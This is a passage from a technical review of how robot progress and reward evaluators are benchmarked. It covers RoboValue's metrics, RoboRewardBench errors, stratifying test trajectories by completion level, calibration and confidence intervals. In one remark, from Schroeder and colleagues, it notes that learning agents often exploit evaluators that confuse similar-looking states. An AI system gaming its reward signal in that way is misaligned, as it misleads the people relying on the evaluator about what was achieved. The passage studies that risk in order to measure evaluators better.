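| Clock model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Arm model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cup model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The arm model has a perfect Cycle-VOC because the arm retraces its path when the video runs backwards. The cup and the arm still move together, so reversing a successful video doesn't reveal which one the evaluator is tracking. Testing that requires a video in which one moves without the other.

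Cycle-VOC also adds nothing for an evaluator that scores each image separately, because each frame gets the same score in both directions. LIV, an older model that measures how well an image matches the instruction, gets 8.33 out of 100 on both tests. Reversed videos can also be physically impossible. In a reversed pouring video, for instance, the contents fly back up into the container. An evaluator that gives this an odd score might still do well when a real robot undoes its work.

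### What RoboValue adds

RoboValue covers 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 in simulation and 20 in the real world. Its 2,792 test trajectories fall into six types:

- Expert demonstrations
- Error continuations
- Effective recoveries
- Ineffective recoveries
- Long trajectories in which the scene looks the same at several different stages
- Successful attempts that complete the subtasks in different valid orders

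Human operators steered the robots in all of these trajectories and staged the errors. In one simulated task, the robot holds a pen holder with one arm and puts four pens into it with the other. In one scripted error, the second pen slips out of the gripper. In the error continuation, the operator makes the insertion motion with the empty gripper and then goes on to the remaining pens. This kind of failure should cause the arm model to make errors, and it can end as a near miss, with three of the four pens in the holder. But a staged failure contains one main mistake in an otherwise competent attempt. A half-trained policy may fail much more messily, so results on RoboValue may not carry over to its rollouts.

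The benchmark has a zero-shot track, for evaluators used as released, and a one-shot track, where each evaluator gets one expert demonstration per task. Some evaluators use the demonstration as extra training data, and others use it as a reference for comparison. The benchmark also has a track for evaluators trained on 3,500 expert demonstrations, but Liu and colleagues report no results for it.

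Memory-VOC is ordinary VOC computed on the long trajectories with recurring scenes. In one simulated task, the robot must press buttons a set number of times. If it has to press one button five times, an evaluator that receives only the current image might give 0.2 whenever the button is up and 0.8 whenever it is down. Over ten frames that alternate between the two, the rank correlation between these scores and time is only about 0.17. An evaluator that counts the presses gets 1. The clock model also gets 1, so a high Memory-VOC means little unless Cycle-VOC is also high.

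Success Accuracy measures whether successful attempts end with higher scores than unsuccessful ones at the same task. Let $z_e$ be the average score over the last 2% of attempt $e$, and let $S$ and $F$ be the sets of successful and unsuccessful attempts. Then

$$\text{Success Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|S|\,|F|}\sum_{s \in S}\sum_{f \in F} \mathbf{1}[z_s > z_f]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If three successes end at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and two failures end at 0.75 and 0.4, the success has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so Success Accuracy is 0.83.

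This measure is the only one of the four that uses failed attempts. It needs no threshold for success, so it can fairly compare evaluators with different scales. But an evaluator that ends every success at 0.99 and every failure at 0.95 gets a perfect result, even though a monitor that stops the robot when the score reaches 0.9 would count every failure as a success.

### High VOC with low scores elsewhere

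The table gives results under standard conditions, multiplied by 100. The first three rows are baselines: random numbers, a constant 0.5, and a score that rises linearly with time.

| Evaluator | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC | Success Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.21 | −0.38 | 1.54 | 52.34 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear | 100 | 0 | 100 | 51.33 |
| TOPReward-8B | 81.54 | 38.76 | 39.06 | 67.02 |
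| TOPReward-32B | 93.59 | 25.32 | 90.72 | 59.81 |
| RoboReward-4B | 82.76 | 44.23 | 81.46 | 28.10 |
| Robometer-4B | 86.05 | 89.43 | 2.36 | 81.29 |
| Flora | 94.17 | 83.36 | 90.52 | 89.95 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.25 | 88.52 | 52.15 | 88.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.51 | 96.23 | 89.82 | 90.43 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B Preview (one-shot) | 93.05 | 93.74 | 18.84 | 86.36 |

The linear baseline beats every real evaluator on VOC and Memory-VOC without using the video. VOC contributes only 2% of the overall score on Liu and colleagues' leaderboard, which suggests that they regard it as weak evidence.

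TOPReward-32B comes closest to the linear baseline, with a VOC of 93.59 but a Cycle-VOC of only 25.32. If its forward half matches its ordinary VOC, the backward half must be about −43 (2 × 25.32 − 93.59), so its score tends to keep rising while the robot appears to undo the task. The wording of its prompt may be partly responsible. The model judges whether the video shows a robot completing the task, and a video that runs to the end and then backwards does show that. But the score should then level off after the turning point, giving a Cycle-VOC near 47, so the prompt probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

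TOPReward-32B is also poor at telling successes from failures, with a Success Accuracy of 59.81 compared with 52.34 for random numbers. The smaller TOPReward-8B has a lower VOC but a higher Success Accuracy. The two metrics differ most in a simulated task where the robot stacks three blocks. TOPReward-32B has a VOC of 95.75 on this task but a Success Accuracy of 30.64, so failed attempts usually ended with a higher score than successful ones.

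These results depend on the robot and the task. When Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with different robots, TOPReward-32B's Cycle-VOC rose from 25.32 to 54.42. In the standard simulated tasks, it ranged from −8.38 for putting away a laptop and headphones to 89.04 for a stacking toy.

Robometer-4B has the opposite weakness. It responds well to reversed videos, as expected, because its training included rewound ones, but its Memory-VOC is 2.36. It receives earlier frames, so Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the history is not enough if the evaluator doesn't retain what the robot has already done. Another possible reason is that Robometer receives only eight frames spread over the video so far, and a quick button press could fall between two of them.

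GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, does well on all four measures. Liu and colleagues instructed it to keep credit for completed work and lower its estimate if the robot undid that work. These instructions don't fully explain its results, because Gemini 4 Argon received the same ones and has a Memory-VOC of 52.15. Flora, an open model that rates how much of the task the robot has achieved, scores about the same as GPT-6.1 Sol on Memory-VOC and Success Accuracy. Both models still do badly on the benchmark's tests of failure and recovery.

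Good results on VOC, Cycle-VOC and Success Accuracy together do not show that an evaluator is scoring the right task. Robo-Dopamine 2.0 compares the robot's current state with a reference demonstration. Liu and colleagues gave it videos of successful attempts, first with the correct instruction and then with instructions from other tasks. The correct instruction produced the largest rise in score for only 0.73% of the videos. Its scores seem to depend on the demonstration and hardly on the instruction. That may not matter if the demonstration always shows the right task, but such an evaluator could not detect when a robot had competently done a different task from the one it was given.

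### Ties and differences between models

Success Accuracy counts a tie as an error, so the constant baseline, which ties every pair, scores 0. This rule also penalises evaluators with coarse scales. RoboReward rates an attempt on five levels, so a success and a near miss can easily get the same rating. RoboReward-4B's Success Accuracy of 28.10 is far below the random baseline, but this does not mean that it usually prefers failures, because ties also lower the score.

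The more common convention gives half credit for a tie. Liu and colleagues don't report how often ties occurred in this test, but when they compared RoboReward-4B's scores for the same video under two different instructions, 55% to 59% of the comparisons were ties. If ties were as common between successes and failures, half credit would raise the model's result from 28 to about 56. That would still be poor, since a model that gives a success and a failure the same score is little help in choosing between them. But it does less damage than a model that scores the failure higher.

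The table also cannot isolate the effect of training only on expert demonstrations. TOPReward has no reward training. Robometer's training data include failures, Flora's include failed and suboptimal actions, and RoboReward's include successful videos cut short to look like partial attempts. The evaluators also receive different inputs, from a single image to 64 frames or several camera views. Robometer-4B and RoboReward-4B start from the same pretrained model, but their Cycle-VOC differs by 45 points. They also differ in training data, training objective and scoring method, any of which could explain the gap.

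The comparison is somewhat cleaner for ProcVLM-2B, because Liu and colleagues tested it both as released and after further training on one expert demonstration per task.

| ProcVLM-2B | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC | Success Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 51.10 | 47.41 | 9.73 | 62.20 |
| After one demonstration | 91.40 | 91.23 | 23.95 | 83.04 |

Training on a single successful demonstration made the evaluator much better at distinguishing successes from failures, so expert data can improve an evaluator's scores on non-expert trajectories. However, its score on the recovery tests hardly changed. The training targets also reflected subtasks and how much the scene had changed within each one, so the experiment doesn't show what the same demonstration would have done with labels that simply increase with time.

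## How does stratifying by completion level expose errors that an average hides?

Success Accuracy divides attempts into successful and unsuccessful ones. The unsuccessful group can include an attempt where the robot never reached the cup and one where it dropped the cup just short of the plate, although the second is much harder to tell from a success. Stratified evaluation groups the test trajectories by how much of the task the robot actually completed, and reports the error for each group. The overall error averages these group errors, weighted by the number of trajectories in each group, so if most of the test trajectories are successes, it mostly reflects the error on successes.

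The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the completion levels before running the evaluator. For the cup task, they could be no contact, contact, cup lifted, cup over the plate, and cup released on the plate.
2. Label each trajectory with the furthest level the robot truly reached. A person can do this from the video, or a program can do it from the simulator's record, but neither should have access to the evaluator's scores.
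3. Run the evaluator on each trajectory and record its final score.
4. Report the results for each level, along with the number of trajectories in it.

The labels may be based on evidence the evaluator doesn't receive. Liang and colleagues took their survey's benchmark videos from RoboChallenge, a platform that tests robot policies and films each attempt with up to three cameras. They labelled each attempt from the views that showed the decisive conditions, and they keep that label when they test an evaluator on a view that hides those conditions.

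### A worked example

Suppose a robot completes the task in 800 of 1,000 test trajectories. The other 200 end at 0, 25, 50 or 75% completion, with 50 at each level. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all trajectories at the same level receive the same final score.

| True completion | Trajectories | Final score | Signed error | Absolute error | Share scored above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
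| 0% | 50 | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.60 | 0% |
| 25% | 50 | 0.70 | +0.45 | 0.45 | 0% |
| 50% | 50 | 0.80 | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0% |
| 75% | 50 | 0.95 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 100% | 800 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 100% |

The overall mean absolute error is

$$\frac{800 \times 0.02 + 50 \times (0.60 + 0.45 + 0.30 + 0.20)}{1000} \approx 0.094$$

The overall error of 0.094 looks small only because the successes have 80% of the weight. If all five levels count equally, the average error is (0.60 + 0.45 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.02)/5 = 0.314. An evaluator that ignored the video and always returned 1 would have an overall error of 0.125, not much worse than this one's.

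Suppose a monitor labels a trajectory successful whenever its final score is above 0.9. It classifies 950 of the 1,000 trajectories correctly, so its accuracy is 95%. The 50 errors are all of the trajectories at the 75% completion level, which it wrongly labels successful.

The overall figures are correct for a policy that succeeds 80% of the time. For another policy, the mean error is

$$E = \sum_k w_k\, a_k$$

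where $a_k$ is the mean absolute error at level $k$ and $w_k$ is the share of the policy's trajectories that end there. Suppose a beginner policy ends 60% of its attempts at 0%, 20% at 25%, 10% at 50%, 5% at 75% and 5% at full completion. The same evaluator then has a mean error of 0.49. This calculation assumes that the beginner's failures get the same scores as the test failures at the same level. If they look very different, even the per-level errors won't carry over.

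Results on real videos can hide errors in the same way. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system for improving robot policies with few human operators, tested twelve evaluators on 3,515 robot videos. One test was whether the evaluator could tell if the task was complete at the end of the video. Gemini 3.5 Flash, prompted much as in GVL but with the frames in chronological order, had the highest accuracy, 86.7%. But the published accuracies and F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) imply that only 17% to 18% of the videos end with the task unfinished, so an evaluator that always answered "finished" would be right 82% to 83% of the time.

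The same figures imply that Gemini recognised only 27% to 29% of the unfinished endings. Zhai and colleagues' evaluator, VLAC-CUT, had a slightly lower overall accuracy of 84.3% but recognised roughly 70% of these endings. Choosing between the two monitors by overall accuracy would therefore favour Gemini, even though it misses most unfinished endings.

### Correct order, wrong size

In the worked example, the score always rises with the completion level, so Success Accuracy is a perfect 1, as is any other measure that only compares the order of the levels. The evaluator is good enough to choose the best of several finished attempts, but it is badly calibrated, because it gives a score of 0.60 to a robot that has achieved nothing.

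When a model ranks the completion levels correctly, its calibration is sometimes easy to repair. One could convert scores of 0.60 to 0, 0.70 to 0.25 and so on, or raise the success threshold to 0.965, halfway between the scores for near misses and successes. But this requires labelled failures at every level, which teams with only expert demonstrations lack. The repair is also fragile, because near misses and successes score only 0.03 apart. If individual near misses varied around 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.015, about one in six would still exceed the new threshold.

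Zhai and colleagues' results show the same difference between ordering and calibration. On expert videos of tasks absent from VLAC-CUT's training data, VLAC-CUT and Gemini 3.1 Pro with chronological frames had nearly the same rank correlation with the annotated progress (0.986 and 0.987), but VLAC-CUT's mean absolute error was 6.0 percentage points and Gemini's was 9.4. On non-expert videos of unfamiliar tasks, VLAC-CUT's error was 9.5 points and Gemini's was 18.3.

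*Dream2Reward* (2026), which presents a reward model trained on successful demonstrations, also reports more than a ranking measure. Its ranking measure is AUC, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure. Because AUC ignores the scale of the scores, the paper adds the difference between the average scores of successes and failures, which is 0.376 for its own model and 0.253 for a competitor. The paper first rescales each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, so the difference shows how well a model separates the two groups relative to its own range, but not whether a half-finished task scores near 0.5. In the worked example, such rescaling raises the difference from 0.22 to 0.57 for the same evaluator.

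### What to report for each level

Let $c_k$ be the true completion at level $k$, and let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the final scores of the $n$ trajectories there. The signed and absolute errors are

$$b_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - c_k), \qquad a_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|s_i - c_k|$$

The signed error shows whether the evaluator gives too much or too little credit. In the worked example, it is positive at every unfinished level and largest where the robot achieved least. But positive and negative errors can cancel, so the absolute error is worth reporting too. If half the trajectories at the 50% level scored 0.2 and the other half 0.8, the signed error would be 0 and the absolute error would be 0.3.

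The false-success rate is the share of trajectories at an unfinished level that score above the success threshold. It should use the threshold that the monitor will use in practice. It should also be reported with the share of completed trajectories that score below the threshold, because an evaluator that scores every trajectory below the threshold has a false-success rate of zero.

A fixed threshold can't fairly compare evaluators that use different scales, so Liang and colleagues count a failed attempt as falsely credited if its final score reaches the median final score of completed attempts at the same task. In the worked example that median is 0.98, so the false-credit rate at the 75% level drops from 100% to 0. This measure suits comparisons between attempts, but a monitor that stops the robot at 0.9 would still stop it too early every time.

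The ordering is best checked separately for each pair of neighbouring levels, by reporting how often the trajectory from the higher level gets the higher score, with half credit for ties. Pooling all the levels would let the easy comparisons dominate the result. In the worked example, 160,000 of the 175,000 possible pairs of trajectories from different levels include a success. An evaluator could get all of these right and still be unable to distinguish 25% completion from 50%.

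Each figure also needs a confidence interval. The Wilson method, a standard one for proportions, gives a 95% interval of 93–100% for 50 false successes out of 50, and 57–100% for 5 out of 5. Real tests often have groups of this size. Liang and colleagues measured false credit on 33 attempts that had achieved nothing, and found rates of 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 21% for Robometer and 58% for TOPReward. The Wilson intervals are roughly 7–31%, 11–38% and 41–73%, so the data don't clearly separate the first two models, but TOPReward does look worse than both. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the 33 attempts come from only 11 tasks and attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other. Resampling whole tasks would give more realistic intervals.

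### Three ways to define the levels

The levels can be fractions of the task, which works well when the task consists of similar parts. If a robot has to put four pens in a holder, each pen is naturally worth 25%. In other tasks the weights are a choice. In the cup task, a secure grasp is worth 50% if grasping and placing count equally, but 30% if the fraction reflects how long an expert takes. A scale from 0 to 1 also cannot represent attempts that leave things worse than they were. Zhai and colleagues use negative labels for these, so a cup knocked off the table can rank below one that the robot never touched.

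Using ordered subgoals avoids having to choose weights. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluator that writes out its reasoning before it gives a progress score. The paper defines the following levels for four families of tasks.

| Level | Pick up | Pick and place | Open or close a door or drawer | Turn an appliance on or off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails to approach the object | Fails to approach the object | Fails to approach the door or drawer | Fails to approach the button or lever |
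| 2 | Approaches it | Approaches it | Approaches it | Approaches it |
| 3 | Makes contact | Makes contact | Makes contact | Adjusts it successfully |
| 4 | Picks it up | Picks it up | Starts to move it | |
| 5 | | Keeps hold of it | Finishes moving it | |
| 6 | | Approaches the target location | | |
| 7 | | Places it there | | |

A trajectory at a given level has completed all the earlier steps. At "contact" in a pick-and-place task, for example, the robot reaches the object but does not get a stable grasp. Schroeder and colleagues designed this scheme to generate training data, with about the same number of trajectories at each level within a family. They report that this balance made the evaluator less over-optimistic than a mixture dominated by expert data did.

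The same scheme can define test groups that separate similar-looking states by what the robot has achieved, such as touching an object versus holding it, or lining it up with the target versus releasing it there. Schroeder and colleagues warn that learning agents often exploit evaluators that confuse such states.

But level numbers mean different things in different task families. Level 3 is a success for an appliance and an early failure for pick-and-place, so results should not be pooled across families by level number. The levels are also ranked without defined distances between them. The ranking is enough to calculate false-success rates and check the ordering, but signed and absolute errors require a numerical value for each level. If the levels are equally spaced, contact has a value of 2/3 in a pick-up task and 1/3 in pick-and-place.

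A fixed sequence of steps also describes some failures better than others. If a robot is told to move the cup but neatly places a bowl on the plate instead, the attempt belongs at level 1, as does one in which the robot never moves. An evaluator may score these two attempts very differently, so failed attempts should have a second label for the cause of the failure.

Human ratings are useful when a task has no obvious parts, such as wiping a table or tidying a cloth. A rater can judge the overall result, but two raters may disagree about what a 3 out of 5 means. Converting other labels to ratings creates further problems. *FLORA* (2026), which describes how the Flora model was built, converts a completion fraction $p$ to a five-point rating by

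$$s = 1 + \mathrm{round}(4p)$$

so that 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A robot that has put away nine of ten objects also gets a 5, because 4 × 0.9 rounds to 4. Some of the source datasets record only success or failure, and there every failure becomes a 1. An attempt that got 75% of the way would then be a 4 in one dataset and a 1 in another. This is a practical way to combine training data, but as a way to define test groups it would hide near misses at both ends of the scale.

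### When the groups themselves mislead

Finer levels leave fewer trajectories in each group. A test set of 1,000 trajectories spread over 20 tasks and seven levels averages about seven per combination, and a random sample will have far fewer in some. If most of the near misses come from one difficult task, a high error at that level may be due to the task. Choosing trajectories by outcome instead of at random helps. Liang and colleagues drew their initial pool of 1,500 rollouts from attempts with zero, partial and full scores. When a group is still too small, merging neighbouring levels is better than reporting a percentage based on three trajectories.

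Attempts that reach a completion level and then lose it are harder to stratify. In over half of the attempts in Liang and colleagues' benchmark, true completion falls at least once. Suppose 50 trajectories reach 75%, but in 25 of them the robot then drops the object and completion falls to 0%. An evaluator that correctly scores the final state of each trajectory gives an average of 37.5%. If all 50 are labelled 75%, this evaluator wrongly appears to give far too little credit.

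Studies differ in how they score attempts that lose progress. Schroeder and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the success condition holds at any moment. In Zhai and colleagues' refrigerator task, a robot that drops a beaker fails even if it picks the beaker up again and finishes the task. A careful test would record both the furthest and the final level, and report attempts separately where the two differ. Robometer's failure-detection test makes a related distinction between irreversible failures, such as drops and spills, and attempts that stall or end too soon. Recording the furthest and final levels still leaves out some of what happened. The RoboValue benchmark includes matched trajectories that start from the same failure, and there an error continuation can end at the same level as an ineffective recovery, in which the robot tried to correct its mistake.

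Disputed labels distort the results most when a small group is next to a large one. Suppose the labeller in the worked example mistakes 2% of the 800 successes for near misses, perhaps because the gripper hides the moment of release. That adds 16 trajectories to the 50 at the 75% level, so 24% of the enlarged group are really successes. A perfect evaluator would then appear to have a false-success rate of 24% at that level. A second person checking the near misses would catch most of these mistakes. Liang and colleagues leave out effects that cannot be confirmed from any camera view. This keeps the labels reliable but probably makes the test easier, since an evaluator is likely to struggle with videos of those effects too.

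Finally, an evaluator may do well on a group because it trained on very similar examples. Zhai and colleagues' full dataset has 28,167 video records from 22,978 episodes, so some episodes appear more than once. Splitting such a dataset by video could put two recordings of the same attempt on opposite sides of the split. Tasks can also overlap, so Zhai and colleagues report familiar and unfamiliar tasks separately. On non-expert videos, VLAC-CUT's mean absolute error was 9.6 points for familiar tasks and 9.5 for unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar tasks don't seem to have been easier, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they did not train on this data, had errors of 17.9 and 18.3. VLAC-CUT's accuracy on failures therefore does not seem to depend on training on the same tasks.

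Testing on new tasks doesn't rule out leakage, because the training and test failures can still come from the same source. If a program creates failures by inserting random movements into demonstrations, an evaluator trained on some of these failures may do well on the rest at every completion level but misjudge the failures of a real policy. Rollouts from policies that contributed no training data are a stricter test.

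## How do evaluators score trajectories that stop at different points?

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, rated 2,831 robot videos from 1 to 5 according to how much of the task the robot had completed by the end. Their benchmark, RoboRewardBench, uses these ratings to compare 22 models, including the team's own RoboReward evaluators. The ratings make it possible to report errors separately for each completion level, but the published results are averages over all five, so they don't show directly which levels the models score least accurately. Some of this can be inferred from the makeup of the test set and from two other studies, which compare errors on expert and non-expert videos and track a progress score through a policy's own rollouts.

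### The five ratings

The ratings depend only on the final state, so a robot that makes progress and then undoes it gets no credit for the progress. The last column shows how the ratings apply to the cup task.

| Rating | Final state | Cup task |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no success | Nothing relevant to the goal has changed | The cup is where it started |
| 2, minimal progress | A small but insufficient change | The cup has moved slightly towards the plate |
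| 3, partial completion | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet | The cup is standing next to the plate |
| 4, near completion | One minor requirement is unmet | The cup is on the plate, but the gripper is still holding it |
| 5, perfect completion | All requirements are met | The cup is on the plate and the gripper has let go |

Of the 2,831 videos, 1,000 are rollouts from RoboArena, a project in which human evaluators give robot policies a task and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues converted these scores to the five ratings. The other 1,831 videos come from expert demonstrations. A complete demonstration gets a 5, and the lower ratings come from demonstrations that the team cut short or paired with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot neatly putting a pepper in a pot gets a 1 if the new instruction is to clean the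 pot. This mismatch tests whether an evaluator takes the instruction into account, but the robot in the video makes no mistakes.

GPT-5 mini helped write the new instructions and checked the ratings. One person then reviewed each test video while able to see the rating and GPT-5 mini's reasoning, and Lee and colleagues removed any example the reviewer rejected. This probably removed many of the borderline cases, which are the hardest for an evaluator. It may also have favoured GPT-5 mini, which came second in the test, because reviewers who read its reasoning were more likely to agree with it.

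### Average errors on RoboRewardBench

The benchmark uses mean absolute error, so an error of 1 means the model is off by one rating on average. The table lists the five best models overall and two others of interest.

| Evaluator | Overall error | Overall rank | Error on RoboArena rollouts | Rank on RoboArena rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | 1 | 0.768 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 2 | 0.862 | 5 |
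| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 3 | 1.028 | 11 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.845 | 4 | 0.806 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 5 | 1.234 | 18 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 7 | 0.847 | 3 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 11 | 1.002 | 10 |

The overall error is a poor measure of how well evaluators score non-expert trajectories. Lee and colleagues average it over 23 source datasets with equal weight, so RoboArena has about 4% of the weight even though it supplies 35% of the videos. The remaining 96% comes from expert demonstrations, whether complete, shortened or paired with another instruction.

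On the RoboArena rollouts alone, the ranking changes a lot. GPT-5 falls from third to eleventh and Gemini 3 Pro from fifth to eighteenth, while Qwen3-VL 8B, a much smaller open model, rises to third. Differences of a few hundredths mean little with 1,000 videos, but Gemini 3 Pro's error is almost 0.4 larger than Qwen3-VL's. Choosing an evaluator for real rollouts by its overall error could easily lead to a poor choice.

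RoboReward-8B is Qwen3-VL 8B trained further on about 45,000 rated examples, so comparing the two models shows the effect of that training. It reduced the error from 0.894 to 0.660 (26%) on the demonstration datasets, but only from 0.847 to 0.768 (9%) on the RoboArena rollouts, even though the training data included 7,337 RoboArena examples with other tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that the same procedure altered the demonstrations for both training and testing, so RoboReward-8B had already trained on that kind of unfinished attempt.

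Training made some results worse. On Austin VIOLA, a dataset of household tasks such as making coffee, the error rose from 0.700 to 1.200, although only 60 of the test videos come from that dataset. RoboReward-8B's error ranges from 0.100 to 1.394 across the 23 datasets, and GPT-5's from 0.211 to 1.366. Because errors differ so much between datasets, anyone breaking them down by rating would need to check that the videos with a given rating don't come mostly from one or two difficult datasets.

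### What an average error can conceal

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of videos at each rating. An evaluator whose only mistake is rating every 4 as a 5 would have a mean error of 0.2, far lower than any of the 22 models, but it would score every near miss as a complete success. An evaluator that ignores the video and always answers 3 would have a mean error of 1.2. Four of the 22 models have a larger error than that on RoboRewardBench, although the benchmark's mix of ratings may be different.

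The mean error also doesn't show whether ratings are too high or too low. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with three videos rated by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a 2025 Google DeepMind model designed for robotics and for estimating progress.

- The instruction was to pull out a drawer. The gripper collapsed to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave the attempt a 5.
- On another attempt at the same task, the robot did open the drawer, and the model gave it a 2.
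- The robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel. In the last frame it seemed to be still holding the monkey above the towel, and the model gave the attempt a 5.

When Lee and colleagues prompted the model to describe the first video in detail, it identified the objects correctly, including the label on a can in the background. But its description also included the fingers closing around the handle and the robot pulling back, which did not happen. Its description of the successful attempt ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. The model may therefore fill in the usual sequence of events when it can't follow what the gripper is doing. However, it produced these descriptions after the ratings, so they don't necessarily reflect what the ratings were based on. Lee and colleagues chose these videos as examples of failure, so the videos don't show how often such mistakes happen.

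All the general-purpose models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do better in some respects. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol usually scores successes above failures at the same task, but that result depends only on the order of the scores. Zhai and colleagues also measured the size of the errors, in tests that include GPT-5.5 and two newer Gemini models.

### Non-expert behaviour compared with new tasks

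Zhai and colleagues divide their 3,515 test videos into four groups, according to whether the behaviour is expert and whether the task appears in the training data of their evaluator, VLAC-CUT. They count a video as non-expert if the annotated progress falls at any point, regardless of how far the robot gets. A video in which the robot picks up a cup and then stops therefore counts as expert, while one in which it drops the cup, picks it up again and finishes the task counts as non-expert.

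Annotators marked progress at 11 to 14 moments per video on average. On their scale, 0 is the starting state, 100 is completion, and negative values are allowed. Zhai and colleagues drew straight lines between the marks to get a value for each frame. The table gives the mean absolute error over all frames of a video, in points on this scale. The GPT and Gemini models received the frames in chronological order.

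| Evaluator | Expert, familiar tasks (1,043 videos) | Expert, new tasks (1,043) | Non-expert, familiar tasks (713) | Non-expert, new tasks (716) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAC-CUT | 6.4 | 6.0 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 15.4 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.9 | 9.4 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.0 | 9.3 | 18.1 | 18.3 |
| RoboReward | 19.5 | 21.4 | 18.5 | 19.3 |
| Robometer | 20.1 | 20.8 | 22.2 | 22.0 |
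| TOPReward | 31.8 | 31.1 | 34.8 | 35.0 |

For VLAC-CUT, non-expert behaviour adds 3.2 points of error on familiar tasks and 3.4 on new ones, while new tasks themselves add no error. The other evaluators also have similar errors on both sets of tasks, though the split between familiar and new tasks doesn't reflect their training. Non-expert behaviour increases error most for the two Gemini models, whose errors are about twice as large as on expert videos.

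This result can't show how an evaluator trained only on expert demonstrations would do, because VLAC-CUT's training data include 9,185 non-expert videos. The extra 3 points or so on non-expert videos could come from the drops in progress. VLAC-CUT's average precision at detecting these drops is only 39%, though no other evaluator exceeds 22%. A score of 100% would mean that an evaluator ranked every real drop above everything else.

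The expert and non-expert groups also differ in source. About 76% of the non-expert videos come from the team's own recordings, compared with 34% of the expert ones. The team made most of these recordings with one type of robot, whose human operators deliberately dropped objects, missed grasps and went for the wrong object. VLAC-CUT trained on more than 10,000 videos from the same collection. Part of its advantage on non-expert videos may therefore come from having trained on the same robot and setting, and part of Gemini's larger error may come from the camera views rather than the failures. A comparison within the team's own recordings would remove most of this difference, but the published results combine all sources.

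Unlike the other evaluators in the table, RoboReward has a smaller error on non-expert videos than on expert ones. It tends to score completed tasks too low, and true progress is likely to be lower on average in videos where something goes wrong, so low scores will be closer to the truth there. The smaller error therefore probably doesn't mean that RoboReward is better at recognising failures.

Zhai and colleagues also gave the general-purpose models the frames in shuffled order, which had helped Gemini 1.5 Pro in the tests by Ma and colleagues. Shuffling makes the newer models much less accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error on non-expert videos rises from about 18 points to more than 28, and its rank correlation with the annotated progress falls from about 0.77 to 0.39. The newer model may be better at following events from one frame to the next, which would help it detect when the robot drops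 something. But time is a fairly good guide to progress even in many flawed attempts, so a model that relied on it would benefit from ordered frames too. The error of a score that simply rises with time would help to separate these explanations, but Zhai and colleagues don't report it.

### A demonstration-trained score on a policy's own rollouts

*Progress Predicts Policy* offers more direct evidence about training on demonstrations alone. It trained a network to predict progress from 6,500 demonstrations of 130 simulated tasks, with no failures and with labels based on elapsed time. The network also learned to imitate the demonstrators' actions, so the time labels were not its only training signal. The resulting policy then attempted 40 of these tasks 50 times each. It succeeded in about 51.5% of the 2,000 attempts, which leaves roughly 970 failures produced by a policy acting on its own.

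The final progress score separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.84, so a random failure scored higher than a random success in about one pair in six. Successful attempts ended at a median score of 0.97, and failures tended to end lower. A score based only on the number of seconds elapsed could not have separated them this way, because failed attempts usually run until the time limit. So some of what the network learned from successes carries over to failures.

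Among attempts still running after five seconds, the AUROC was 0.78. The score may therefore be useful as an early warning, although differences between tasks may partly explain the result. After five seconds, a robot is further through a short task than a long one, and this policy succeeded less often on the group of long tasks than on the others. If the AUROC was calculated across all 40 tasks together, a score that only distinguished short tasks from long ones would do better than chance. Calculating the AUROC separately for each task would rule this out.

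The time labels seem to have helped. A version of the network trained only to imitate actions had an AUROC of 0.73 at the end of a rollout and 0.56 after five seconds. But that version produced its own rollouts, so its failures may have been easier or harder to recognise.

In 30% of the failures, or about 290 attempts, the progress score came within 0.1 of the completion label at some point. A monitor that stopped the robot at a score of 0.9 would have stopped these attempts and counted them as successes. Some of these errors may be small, since a robot that puts a bowl down just beside its target has done most of the task. A breakdown by completion level would show how many of the 290 were near misses and how many were like the empty grasp in the cup task. *Progress Predicts Policy* acknowledges that its score may rely on an "arm clock", much like the arm model.

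The monitor also shares most of its network with the policy. If the network does not detect that the gripper has missed the bowl, the policy may continue as if the gripper were holding it while the score keeps rising. A separate evaluator might not make the same mistake at the same time. On the other hand, these were familiar tasks in simulation, which should be easier than new tasks on a real robot.

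### Are the scores mostly too high?

Evaluators score these trajectories differently. Zhai and colleagues counted a task as complete if annotated progress at the end of the video was at least 90, and applied the same threshold to each evaluator's final score. Their published accuracy and F1 scores imply the following error rates, to within about four percentage points.

| Evaluator | Unfinished endings scored as complete | Completed endings scored as unfinished |
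|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 1% |
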